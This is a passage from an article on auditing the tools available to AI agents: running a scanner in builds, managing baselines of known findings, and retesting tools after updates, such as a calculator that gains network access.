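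Companies can run all of these checks whenever they build the software. Agent Audit can stop a build when it finds a flaw above a chosen severity, and it scanned about 22,000 lines of Python in under a second. It can also compare results with a stored baseline and report only new findings. This helps when adding the scanner to an old project with hundreds of warnings, but gaps recorded in the baseline produce no further warnings. Each baseline entry should therefore have an owner and a review date.

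Build checks don't cover tools that other people maintain. Given Kan and colleagues' findings, a company also can't rely on the framework to prompt a new audit after an update. For a local tool, a changed hash can prompt the audit, but for remote servers the company needs to run live tests on a schedule.

When one tool changes, the auditor usually needs to retest only that tool's rows and any chains it belongs to. A change to a shared wrapper means retesting every tool that uses it. In both cases, the auditor should check what the tool can reach before testing the existing marks. For example, if an update lets the calculator fetch exchange rates, it may become a fifth tool that can reach the internal network, but its row would still be marked "not needed".
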